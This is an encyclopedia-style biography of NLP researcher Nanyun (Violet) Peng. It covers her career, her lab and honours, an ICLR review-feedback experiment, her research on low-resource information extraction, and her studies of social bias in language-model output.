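# Nanyun (Violet) Peng: career and research in natural language processing

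## Career, research group, honours and present post

Nanyun (Violet) Peng is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field of building programs that analyse and produce human language. She is an associate professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and by her own account was on leave in October 2026 and working at Google. She began in information extraction, which turns free text into structured facts such as names, relations and events. Much of her research deals with language models, programs that assign probabilities to text and can generate it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In later work, she has measured social bias in the text these models generate and looked for ways to make it follow a plot or verse form, or include required words.

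### Education and university posts

Peng's homepage lists three degrees from Peking University under 2012: bachelor's degrees in computational linguistics and in economics, and a master's in computer science. She took her doctorate at the Center for Language and Speech Processing at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where she wrote papers with faculty members including Mark Dredze and Jason Eisner. In March 2017, while still a doctoral candidate, she gave a talk at George Mason University (2017) on how information extraction systems relied on plentiful human-labelled training examples, which most languages and subject areas lack. Her thesis, *Jointly Learning Representations for Low-Resource Information Extraction* (2017), was on the same topic.

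The same year, she joined the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California (USC) as a computer scientist. She became a research assistant professor in USC's computer science department in 2018 and a research lead at the institute in 2019. UCLA hired her as an assistant professor in 2020, but she kept an adjunct title at USC and an affiliation with the institute until 2022. Because of this overlap, her group's early papers and students are split between the two universities.

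She became a tenured associate professor at UCLA in May 2024. Her courses there have included undergraduate NLP and a graduate seminar on natural language generation. From 2021 she was also a part-time Amazon Visiting Academic, first with the Alexa AI group and then with the "AGI" organisation that succeeded it.

### The move to Google

Peng appears to work at Google while on leave from UCLA. The clearest evidence is her X profile, where in October 2026 she described herself as on leave from UCLA and as a scientist and manager at Google. She also helped run the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, and on 5 December 2026 its *Organizers* page listed her affiliation as "Google & University of California, Los Angeles". Her homepage still lists UCLA and Amazon, but its latest news is from 2024.

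Peng's start date at Google is unknown, and she may not have been there during the 2025 conference. Another ICLR page, *2025 Organizing Committee*, lists only UCLA as her affiliation, as does a paper she co-wrote in April 2025. The two ICLR pages also differ on one of the ethics chairs, Ninareh Mehrabi, who is listed under USC on one and Meta on the other, so ICLR probably updated some affiliations after the event. UCLA's *Nanyun (Violet) Peng* page still listed her as an associate professor in June 2026, which is consistent with a leave of absence and does not suggest a resignation. It is unclear whether her Amazon appointment continues.

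### The PLUS Lab

Peng directs the PLUS Lab (Peng's Language Understanding and Synthesis Lab) at UCLA. She says the lab aims to develop NLP techniques that "lower communication barriers and make AI agents true companions for humans". She treats creativity as central to this aim, arguing that a system that can offer something new is a better partner in conversation and problem-solving. The lab also works on models that handle both images and text, on automatic evaluation, and on languages and domains with little labelled data.

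In *Q&A with Professor Violet Peng*, an interview with UCLA's Samueli School of Engineering, Peng said that undergraduates help to build datasets and judge what the systems write, while graduate students develop the models and need a grounding in mathematics, machine learning and linguistics. No reliable automatic test exists for whether a pun is good or a story is moving, and she called human judging essential at that stage of the research. Gifts from donors help to pay for this judging and for the students.

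Larger sums come from government and industry. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research funder within the US Department of Defense, began supporting the group's work on "information pathways" in 2022. In January of that year Amazon's Alexa AI made a gift for research on creative generation, and Cisco gave a faculty award for research on generative models that extract information. Amazon sponsored further research in 2023 and 2024.

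EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of the field's main conferences, accepted nine papers from Peng's group in 2020 and sixteen in 2024, with both counts including the second-tier "Findings" volume. By May 2025, dblp, a computer science bibliography, had numbered her conference papers up to 171 on its *Nanyun Peng 0001* page.

Rujun Han took his doctorate at USC under Peng and Aram Galstyan, with a thesis on reasoning about events. His homepage lists his employer as AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon, but by 2026 he was at Google Cloud AI Research. There he worked with Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) on *RubricEM*, which trains a model to search for evidence and write long reports. Because this task has no answer key, another model scores each stage of the work against written criteria. Peng was not involved in that project. Po-Nien Kung joined her UCLA group after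 a research assistantship at National Taiwan University. He works on models trained to follow instructions, and in 2023 he and Peng published a paper that questioned how far such models learn to do so.

Some of the group's recent research falls outside extraction, bias and controlled writing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper, bears on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Salman Rahman, Peng and their co-authors recruited human judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about it. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, while others consulted a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall, with a gain of 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had first misjudged the claims. The team also tested AI judges with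 personas that mimicked these beliefs, and they reached 78.5% accuracy, against 70.1% for the humans.

Two projects from 2026 show how far the range now extends. Both appear on the author page *Nanyun Peng* in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers:

- Liu Martin, Lucas Bandarkar and Peng worked on translation with "mixture-of-experts" models, whose networks consist of many sub-networks, only a few of them active for any one token. They deleted half of these experts with almost no loss in translation quality, and after a short round of retraining could delete three quarters.
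- Alexander Taylor and colleagues, Peng and Kai-Wei Chang among them, tested automated theorem provers on exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. They posed each problem twice, once with the definitions of a standard library of formal mathematics and once with the book's own. Performance was lower by an average factor of 2.18 on the book's version, although the mathematics was equivalent.

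### Collaborators

Peng's most frequent collaborator is Chang, a professor of computer science at UCLA. The earliest joint papers on her homepage date from 2019, when she was still at USC. Two are about transferring a grammatical parser from one language to another, and the third, written with the doctoral student Emily Sheng, began their work on bias in generated text. Chang co-wrote 23 of the roughly 80 papers Peng selected for that page, the newest of which are from 2024. He also co-wrote six of her thirteen 2026 papers in the ACL Anthology. With their joint 2025 papers from her publication list and dblp, the total is at least 37, and probably higher because her homepage lists only a selection.

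Peng has worked with other researchers on particular subjects. Premkumar Natarajan worked with her and Chang on bias and event extraction. She worked with Smaranda Muresan and Tuhin Chakrabarty, then at Columbia University, on sarcasm, similes and metaphor. She worked on two systems for writing long stories with Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, his student Kevin Yang, and Yuandong Tian, then at Meta. The four then worked on a method of alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Guy Van den Broeck, another UCLA professor, contributed methods from logic and probability for making a model meet strict requirements.

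The Amazon appointment led to both funding and papers. Tagyoung Chung of Amazon co-wrote at least six papers with her between 2022 and 2025, on subjects including puns, song lyrics and training data for mathematical reasoning.

### Honours and grants

Peng's first listed award is the 2016 Fred Jelinek Fellowship, which supported her as a doctoral student. It is named after the speech-recognition pioneer who had directed the Johns Hopkins language and speech centre. In 2022 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) chose her for its early career track, in which selected researchers present a body of work rather than a single result. Her paper for the track, *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness*, combined two subjects that she had mostly studied in separate papers until then.

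*NewsEdits* won Peng and her student Alexander Spangher, its first author, the outstanding paper award of the same year from the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). It is a dataset of successive versions of news articles, with a set of problems that require reasoning about a whole document. I-Hung Hsu, also of her group, won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on deep learning for graphs. At EMNLP 2024, six of the group's sixteen papers received best paper nominations.

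Several of her other honours are research funding awards. JPMorgan named her an outstanding faculty researcher in 2021. In 2023 she received a Google Research Scholar award, for early-career academics, and a research grant from the Okawa Foundation, a Japanese body that supports work on information and telecommunications.

In April 2024, Peng received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's highest honour for early-career faculty. It is the largest of her awards with a published sum, worth $586,000 over five years according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Receives NSF Early Career Award*. It funds research and teaching on insertion-based language models, which generate text by inserting words into existing text as well as adding to its end.

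### Running conferences, and an experiment on reviewers

In NLP and machine learning, conferences publish much of the research that would appear in journals in other sciences, and their programme chairs oversee which papers are accepted. Peng became a programme chair after years in lesser roles; EMNLP named her an outstanding area chair in 2019. She was one of four programme chairs of ICLR 2025, under a senior programme chair, Carl Vondrick. Later that year she was a programme chair of EMNLP in Suzhou, with Christos Christodoulopoulos, Tanmoy Chakraborty and Carolyn Rose (EMNLP, 2025, front matter).

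The ICLR post came at a difficult time for peer review. ICLR reported that it received 11,603 submissions, 4,341 more than the year before, and accepted 3,704. It needed 18,325 reviewers, more than twice as many as in 2024, and authors at such conferences were already complaining of short, vague reviews. In October 2024, Peng and her fellow organisers announced in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that they would test automated advice to reviewers. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs would see the advice, and it would not be used in decisions on papers.

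Peng is one of the nine authors of the resulting study. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a chain of five calls to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed it together with the paper. Two calls drafted comments on vague criticisms, on questions that the paper already answered and on unprofessional remarks; the others merged the drafts, removed mistakes and nitpicking, and put the result in order. The feedback then had to pass four automatic checks. Of 44,831 reviews, 22,467 fell into the feedback group and 18,946 of those received comments; most of the rest needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, against 9.4% in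 the control group. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but conscientious reviewers may be the likeliest to revise, and the comparison that randomisation protects, between everyone selected and everyone not, gives a gain of only 14 words. On the same comparison authors' rebuttals were 6% longer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% for papers with at least one selected review, 30.8% for those with none). The direct evidence on quality is thinner: two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time, but the team had drawn that sample from reviewers who took up more than 60% of the suggestions. The study later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*

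## Extracting facts from text with few labelled examples

Peng's 2017 thesis dealt with "low-resource" extraction, in which labelled examples are scarce. Labels were expensive to make, and a system that did well on newspaper text did much worse on social media.

Peng addressed this problem by learning "representations" jointly. A representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for a word or character to capture how it is used. When one network is trained on two related tasks, the examples for both shape the same vectors, so a task with few labels can benefit from one with many. In her talk at George Mason University, Peng named three substitutes for labels: statistics on how characters and words occur in raw text, labels made for other tasks or domains, and the structure of language and of the problem itself. Her work on Chinese names used the first two, and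 her work on medical papers added the third.

### Names in Chinese social media

Named entity recognition means finding names in text and sorting them into types such as person or organisation. Spaces and capital letters make this easier in English, but Chinese has no capitals and puts no spaces between words. One post in Peng and Dredze (2015), *Named Entity Recognition for Chinese Social Media with Jointly Trained Embeddings*, contains the string 杨素晗闵日记肖立伟, three people's names in a row. The middle name, 闵日记 (Min Riji), is a surname followed by 日记, which is also the ordinary word for "diary". A program that first divides the text into words could easily pick out "diary" and miss the name. A list of known names has limited use because almost any character can appear in a Chinese given name.

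Peng and Dredze built a corpus of 1,890 messages from Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. They chose messages with several uncommon words because a random sample would have contained few names. Crowd workers marked mentions of people, organisations, locations and geo-political entities such as cities, whether by name or by common noun ("mother").

The baseline was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each character as the beginning, inside or end of a name, or as outside any name, and picks the best sequence of labels for the whole sentence. It scored 88.6 on a standard test of formal Chinese but 35.0 on Weibo names. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds), multiplied by 100.

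To improve on this, Peng and Dredze used about 2.26 million unlabelled Weibo messages. They gave each character a separate vector for each position it could take in a word, and trained the vectors jointly to predict neighbouring characters in the raw messages and to find names in the labelled ones. F1 on names rose by nine points, to 44.1.

Peng and Dredze next used word segmentation, the task of dividing a sentence into words, which had far more labelled text. *Improving Named Entity Recognition for Chinese Social Media with Word Segmentation Representation Learning* (2016) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text in order and carries information from one character to the next. The LSTM learned to segment news text, and the name recogniser used its internal vectors as input. Training then maximised a weighted sum of the two objectives, λL(segmentation) + L(names),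 so errors in finding names also changed the LSTM.

F1 on names rose from 44.1 to 48.4, and on common-noun mentions from 40.4 to 45.7. These gains depended on sharing the vectors. When the recogniser received only the segmenter's final word boundaries, its score on names fell to 42.9. With vectors from a segmenter trained beforehand it reached 46.2, so joint training accounted for about half of the improvement. Joint training made segmentation worse, however, with a score of 90.7 against 93.3 for a network trained on segmentation alone.

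Errors in the labels were part of the difficulty. Of 150 sampled errors from the 2015 system, 65 were mistakes in the corpus, mostly mentions that the crowd workers had missed. After two other researchers, Hangfeng He and Xu Sun, corrected the corpus, the 2016 method scored 55.3 on names but still found fewer than half of them.

Peng and Dredze later extended the approach to four datasets at once, covering segmentation and names in both news and social media. Ren, Peng and Wang (2018), in *Scalable Construction and Reasoning of Massive Knowledge Bases*, describe a network with a shared core, an adapter for each domain and an output layer for each task. It could draw on 16,814 news sentences labelled for names, compared with 1,350 Weibo messages. Segmentation errors remained a problem for other groups. Jia, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Uncertain Segmentation Information into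 Chinese NER for Social Media Text*, kept all the possible divisions of a sentence instead of choosing one, and improved on earlier methods by 2%.

### Drugs, genes and mutations across sentences

Peng did her best-known early work on medical text at Microsoft Research, with Hoifung Poon, Chris Quirk, Kristina Toutanova and Wen-tau Yih. Doctors choosing a cancer treatment may need to know which drugs work against a tumour with a particular mutation. The answer is often in the research literature but spread over several sentences. *Cross-Sentence N-ary Relation Extraction with Graph LSTMs* (Peng, Poon and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a reader can link a drug, a gene and a mutation only by reading two consecutive sentences together. The first reports the mutation L858E in the gene EGFR, and the second states that all the patients responded to the drug gefitinib.

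The method has four steps:

1. A program turns the passage into a graph. Each word is a node, and links connect neighbouring words, words with a grammatical relation (such as a verb and its object), and parts of the text with a discourse relation.
2. The graph contains loops, which make training slow and unstable, so the method splits it into two graphs without loops. One holds the links that point forward in the text and the other those that point backward.
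3. An LSTM passes information along the forward links and then along the backward ones. Each word ends up with a vector that reflects its context, including words in other sentences.
4. A classifier takes the vectors for the drug, the gene and the mutation and estimates the probability that the passage states a relation between them.

The change to the LSTM is in how it updates its memory. At word t, the new memory is

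c(t) = i(t) ⊙ c̃(t) + Σ f(t, j) ⊙ c(j)

where c̃(t) is the new content, i(t) is a gate that controls how much of it to admit, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The sum covers every word j with a link into t, and f(t, j) controls how much of that word's memory to keep. An ordinary LSTM has only one term in this sum, for the previous word. Here a word can receive information directly from a distant one, and the weights behind each gate depend on the type of link.

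No labelled dataset existed for this task, so the team used "distant supervision", which takes labels from a database of known facts. They searched about a million full-text articles for drug–gene–mutation triples listed in two hand-built databases. A passage counted as a positive example if it mentioned a known triple within three consecutive sentences. This produced 3,462 positive examples from only 59 distinct triples. For negative examples, the team sampled an equal number of passages with triples that were not in the databases.

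The graph LSTM classified 80.7% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary LSTM run in both directions reached 80.1%, so the extra links helped only slightly. Training the networks to recognise drug–gene and drug–mutation pairs as well helped more, raising the graph version to 82.0% and the ordinary one to 82.4%. One reason for the graph's small advantage was that automatic grammatical analysis is unreliable on biomedical text. On a separate dataset about gene regulation, replacing the automatic analysis with a correct one raised the graph LSTM's F1 from 34.8 to 35.8.

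These accuracy figures depend on the automatic labels, which are sometimes wrong because a passage can mention a known triple without saying that the three are related. Peng and colleagues therefore asked three researchers who knew the field to check samples of the output. The text supported 75% of the relations to which the system gave a probability of at least 0.9, and 64% of those with a probability of at least 0.5. The stricter threshold produced 1,461 distinct interactions, compared with 530 from single sentences alone. With a quarter of them wrong, the list was better suited to human curators than to doctors, and the team proposed that curators use it as a source of candidates to check.

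A year later, Song, Zhang and colleagues argued in *N-ary Relation Extraction using Graph State LSTM* (2018) that splitting the graph could lose important information. They kept the graph whole and updated all the words in parallel, which was faster and gave the best result on a standard benchmark at the time.

### Events as sentences to complete

By the time Peng moved to UCLA, researchers could start from language models that had already learned much from unlabelled text. Her group used one for event extraction, which involves finding the word that signals an event (the trigger) and the participants, place and other details (the arguments). In *DEGREE*, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a sentence-completion task.

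For each type of event, the model receives the passage, a short description of the event type, three typical trigger words and a template. The template for an attack begins "some attacker attacked some facility, someone, or some organization" and also has slots for the means and place. Given a news report about a bombing in the Gaza Strip, the model produces "Palestinian attacked jeep and soldiers by bomb in Gaza Strip" and identifies "detonated" as the trigger. A simple program then compares the output with the template to recover the attacker, targets, weapon and place. If the passage does not mention a detail, the model leaves that slot unchanged.

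The wording of the template gives the model some of the information it would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples. "Somewhere" suggests a place, and "attacked" separates the attacker from the target. With 1% of the training data from ACE 2005, a standard news corpus, DEGREE scored 55.4 F1 on triggers, while OneIE, the strongest earlier system, scored 38.5. OneIE needed about half of the training data to become competitive on arguments. With all the training data, OneIE was slightly ahead on triggers (74.7 to 73.3) and arguments (56.8 to 55.8).

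Hsu and colleagues also tested whether natural language mattered by replacing the sentences with HTML-like tags. With 10% of the data and the correct triggers supplied, F1 on arguments fell from 57.3 to 51.9. With all the data, it fell by about two points, which supports the idea that the wording makes up for missing examples. Someone still has to write a template for every event type, although each takes about a minute. The model must also process each passage once per type, 33 times for ACE, which would be slow with hundreds of types. *Targeted Augmentation for Low-Resource Event Extraction (2024)* later used DEGREE as its extraction model.

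### Epidemic events in social media posts

The group next applied event extraction to newly emerged diseases, for which labelled text is necessarily scarce. In *Event Detection from Social Media for Epidemic Prediction*, Parekh, Mac and colleagues (2024) introduced SPEED, a dataset of 1,975 English tweets about COVID-19. Trained students marked words that signalled any of seven events: infect, spread, symptom, prevent, control, cure and death. They marked general words such as "infected" or "symptoms", not signs of a particular disease such as "fever", so that a model trained on the tweets could also work for other diseases.

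This worked well for monkeypox. The best model trained only on COVID-19 tweets scored 64.2 F1, while models trained on a small set of monkeypox tweets reached at most 54.1. On Zika and dengue, the COVID-trained model did worse, scoring 56.8 compared with 65.7 for the best model trained on the target diseases. But labels for a new disease take weeks to collect, and the COVID-trained model would be available from the start.

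The team then ran a detector on monkeypox tweets from 2022 and looked for sharp rises in the number of events. This method would have given warnings around 23 May and 29 June, about nine and four weeks before US cases peaked in late July. The paper's abstract instead describes the warnings as four to nine weeks before the World Health Organization's declaration. Doctors had already detected cases by the first warning, and the tweets came from a collection about monkeypox, so detecting a disease that nobody has named yet would be harder.

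In *SPEED++*, Parekh, Kwan and colleagues (2024) added tweets in Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, bringing the dataset to about 5,100 tweets on COVID-19, monkeypox, Zika and dengue. They also labelled 20 kinds of detail, such as who fell ill, where, and what treatment people discussed. To imitate a new outbreak, they trained models only on English COVID-19 tweets and tested them on other languages and diseases. The best system also used artificial training examples in the other languages. The table compares its F1 score on events with that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that received seven worked examples.

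| Test tweets | Best SPEED++ system | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Spanish | 62.6 | 43.2 |
| COVID-19, Hindi | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| COVID-19, Japanese | 48.4 | 36.4 |
| Monkeypox, English | 70.2 | 46.4 |
| Zika and dengue, English | 66.7 | 56.6 |
| Zika and dengue, Spanish | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Zika and dengue, Hindi | 65.2 | 45.5 |
| Zika and dengue, Japanese | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Average | 57.6 | 41.6 |

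The specialised system scored higher than GPT-3.5 on every set, even though GPT-3.5 was scored more leniently. Both did much worse on details than on events, with averages of 33.9 and 18.7.

In a retrospective test on Chinese Weibo posts, a model with no Chinese training data gave a warning by 30 December 2019, three weeks before global tracking of COVID-19 cases began. However, the team had trained it for this test on the full dataset, which included COVID-19 tweets from May 2020, so the disease was not new to the model. One of the posts it flagged blamed a rise in fevers on the flu season, so a similar rise in another winter might not indicate anything unusual.

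Parekh and colleagues also ran the system on one day of tweets in 65 languages. Across 117 countries, the number of events it found correlated with reported COVID-19 cases at 0.73. Some of that correlation probably reflects population, since large countries tend to have more tweets and more cases. They also used the system to group details from six million tweets into lists, which turned up false cures such as cow urine. The team called the system a prototype that was not ready for real use and warned that it could often produce false positives.

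### Large language models and specialised methods

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In two more recent papers, presented at EMNLP in 2025, Parekh, Peng and others found that language models still benefited from methods designed for event detection, especially in specialised fields such as biomedicine, law and epidemiology.

*DiCoRe* detects events in text without any training examples. Doing this in one step requires a language model to understand a long list of event types, find the trigger words and produce the right format. DiCoRe splits the work into stages, and the model first lists any events it finds, without restrictions. A second stage matches them to the permitted types, while a program blocks output in the wrong format. A language model then checks the result. Across nine language models and six datasets, this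 improved average F1 by 4–7% over the best alternative. The alternatives tested included other ways of prompting a model to reason.

*SNaRe* generates training data instead. Artificial examples often have wrong labels or don't read like real text from the field, so SNaRe collects likely trigger words from real unlabelled documents, generates sentences around them, and then looks for events missing from the labels. It beat the best alternative by 3–7% F1 with few or no labelled examples, and by 4–20% when it generated data in other languages. Both papers predate the strongest models of 2026, which may need less help of this kind.

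## Measuring and reducing social bias in generated text

Peng began publishing on social bias in 2019. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and can pick up the prejudices in it. Most earlier research on the problem was on the vectors that represent words, or on tasks with a right answer, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Open-ended text generation has no right answer, so Peng and her colleagues first had to decide what to measure.

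### Regard and the 2019 study

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring "regard", which is whether a text presents a demographic group as respected or looked down on. Researchers had often used sentiment instead, which captures only how positive or negative the language is overall. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of the group, has positive sentiment but shows negative regard for XYZ.

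The team wrote ten sentence openings, five about how others see a person ("XYZ was known for") and five about the person's occupation ("XYZ worked as"). They replaced XYZ with "a woman", "a man", "a Black person", "a White person", "a gay person" or "a straight person", then had two language models, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older model from Google, finish the sentences. Because the openings differed only in the group named, consistent differences between the completions would reflect what the model associated with each group.

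Three people labelled each of 360 completions for both sentiment and regard. The team had replaced the group's name with the placeholder XYZ so that the labellers' own views of the group would not affect their answers. The team kept the 302 completions for which a majority chose positive, neutral or negative regard. Sentiment and regard correlated closely for the openings about respect (0.95) but less so for those about occupation (0.70), since a sentence can name a low-status job in neutral words.

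To score text on a larger scale, the team trained a classifier on 212 of the labelled sentences, starting from BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large body of text. The classifier predicted regard correctly for about 79% of the test sentences, more than 20 percentage points better than the alternatives. But there were only 30 test sentences, so each one changed the accuracy by more than three points.

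The classifier then scored 500 completions for each group and type of opening. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people, with both types of opening. It wrote more negatively about men than women when the opening concerned respect, but more negatively about women when it concerned occupation, where "prostitute" appeared frequently. Google's model showed smaller differences overall. Sentiment scores followed the same general pattern but had smaller gaps in negative text, so a study relying on them could have underestimated the bias.

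In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), Sheng, Chang and colleagues used regard to change what a model wrote. Their search procedure found short strings of tokens, usually nonsense, that shifted the output when placed before the prompt. Some strings made the text more hostile to a chosen group, which helped show where a model was vulnerable. Others made negative text less likely for both groups in a pair and narrowed the gap in negative regard for every pair tested on GPT-2. The search used the labelled sentences from 2019 as its targets, and a regard classifier judged the results. Because this was circular, the team's additional checks by human judges were especially important.

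### Artificial prompts and imperfect classifiers

English-language writers often leave race unstated when someone is White and mention it when someone is not, so few would write "The White person worked as". In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) tested whether this distorts measurements of bias. They had language models classify the sentiment of template sentences, including some adapted from the 2019 study, and changed only the race named. The models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences were about White people. The researchers suspected that this was an artefact of the unusual wording rather than real hostility, but they did not establish the cause.

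The way text is generated can also affect how biased it appears. The survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared several decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. With the same underlying model, methods that produced less varied text appeared less biased on three of the measures tested. On regard, one method's results were more equal across groups than another's, but its text was more negative overall. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) also warned that experimental settings could drastically change the conclusions.

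The regard classifier was trained on completions of fixed openings about six groups, which limited its use on other text. For this reason, *BOLD* (2021), a larger test with openings from Wikipedia, applied it only to gender and race. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) judged the classifier hard to apply to realistic text and trained a replacement on sentences from the web. The language model Mixtral labelled these sentences, so the new classifier could inherit any prejudice in the labels. Researchers still use regard as a measure. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías used negative regard to compare over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL.

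### What counts as bias

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They read 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that many did not explain what behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. About a fifth cited unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, state the values behind their measures, and engage with the people NLP systems affect.

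The 2019 study defined a model as biased against a group if its text causes people to think less highly of that group than of another, but it tested the text and not its effect on readers. In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues took up much of the criticism. They called regard and similar scores "proxy metrics" and distinguished the kinds of harm that might follow. Representational harms are unfair portrayals of a group, and allocational harms are unfair shares of resources. They added a third kind, vulnerability, which arises when, for example, misinformation or leaked personal data exposes a group to further harm. They recommended using several measures at once and suggested that the field try to reduce harm directly instead of lowering a bias score.

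In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), Dev, Sheng and colleagues, including Peng and Chang, matched 43 existing measures to five harms: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and worse quality of service. They also wrote questions for anyone designing a measure, covering its purpose, the groups included and the limits of its data. This answers the complaint about vague definitions better than the one about real harm. Dev and colleagues called it an open question whether such measures capture meaningful distinctions.

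### Bias in the source text

In the interview with UCLA Samueli, Peng said that AI can learn implicit biases from its training data and even amplify them, generating "disturbing outputs" and creating "crises in trust". In her sole-author IJCAI paper, *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (2022), she attributed biased text to training that teaches models surface patterns of word sequences but not the underlying meaning or background knowledge such as social norms. Her explanation is an interpretation, not an experimental result. She treated bias reduction as one application of controlled generation, alongside stories and poetry. The survey she co-wrote gives a wider range of causes, including decoding methods, evaluation standards and whose feedback developers receive after release.

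In *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (2021), Jiao Sun and Peng looked for bias in human writing. They collected 7,854 "Career" and "Personal Life" sections from the Wikipedia biographies of celebrities in eight occupations. They used an event detector developed by Han to list the events in each section, then calculated an odds ratio for each event by dividing its odds of appearing among the events in men's sections by its odds in women's. The detector might have missed more events for one gender, so they tested it on sentences in which they had substituted 50 female and 50 male names, and corrected the counts where its performance differed between genders.

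In the career sections of Wikipedia biographies, "divorce", "marriage" and "wedding" were among the five events most skewed towards women among writers. The list for male writers included "election" and "protest". *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) had already noted that women's biographies mentioned marriage more often, and Sun and Peng showed that this pattern extended to the career sections. When the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930, for example, Wikipedia put the event under "Career" for her and "Personal Life" for him. This difference in placement comes from how editors arranged the pages, whereas a difference in the number of marriages could reflect the lives of the people in the sample. Sun and Peng did not test whether models trained on such pages reproduce the pattern.

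### Reference letters

By 2023, people were using ChatGPT to write professional documents, so the group could study bias in a more realistic setting than sentence completion. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied letters of recommendation. Earlier social science research had found that human-written letters tend to describe women as warm and helpful ("communal" language) and men as leaders and achievers ("agentic" language), and that employers tend to prefer agentic language.

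The first experiment gave ChatGPT only a name, gender, age and occupation. In 120 letters, the odds of agentic words were 1.18 times as high for men as for women, and the odds of communal words were 0.91 times as high. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

In the main experiment, the models also received a biography adapted from Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues swapped names and pronouns to make male and female versions of each biography, so differences in achievement could not explain differences in the letters. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an open model. They then used classifiers to measure the share of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic.

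Letters for men scored higher on all three measures with both models. The clearest difference was in agency, with t-statistics of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. Two of the six results, ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity, had p-values of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With thousands of letters, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If ChatGPT's letters were evenly split by gender, its agency gap was about 0.27 standard deviations, which is modest.

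Wan and colleagues also examined separately the sentences that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters for women, these invented sentences were even less agentic than the full letters, and in its letters for men they were more positive and formal. A second model labeled sentences as invented, and the agency classifier was trained on examples written by ChatGPT, so the concern about biased scoring applies here too. The study covered only two genders and did not test whether employers would respond differently to the letters.

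### Current models and harm in use

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) singled out the reference-letter study as the recent work closest to their ideal of a test grounded in realistic use and tangible effects. They tested seven models on three standard measures of gender and occupation bias, then had them write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on a standard test was also the least biased in realistic writing no more often than chance would predict. Results for the three kinds of writing were also largely unrelated, so bias in a model's stories may be a poor guide to bias in its reference letters.

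Studies of newer models have found similar inconsistency. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten frontier models and reached the conclusion in its title. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found significant differences in opposite directions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one index and no significant difference for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

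The direction of a model's gender bias can also change with the task, which a single bias score would hide. In a Japanese hiring experiment, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models together gave female-named candidates higher scores than identically qualified male-named candidates, and GPT-4o had the strongest preference. When models had to choose academic references in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), GPT-4o favoured articles by men, even where men were not the majority.

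Some of the remaining bias may come from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that reward models ranked higher on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion. For gender and profession, reward models scored stereotyped answers higher regardless of their rank.

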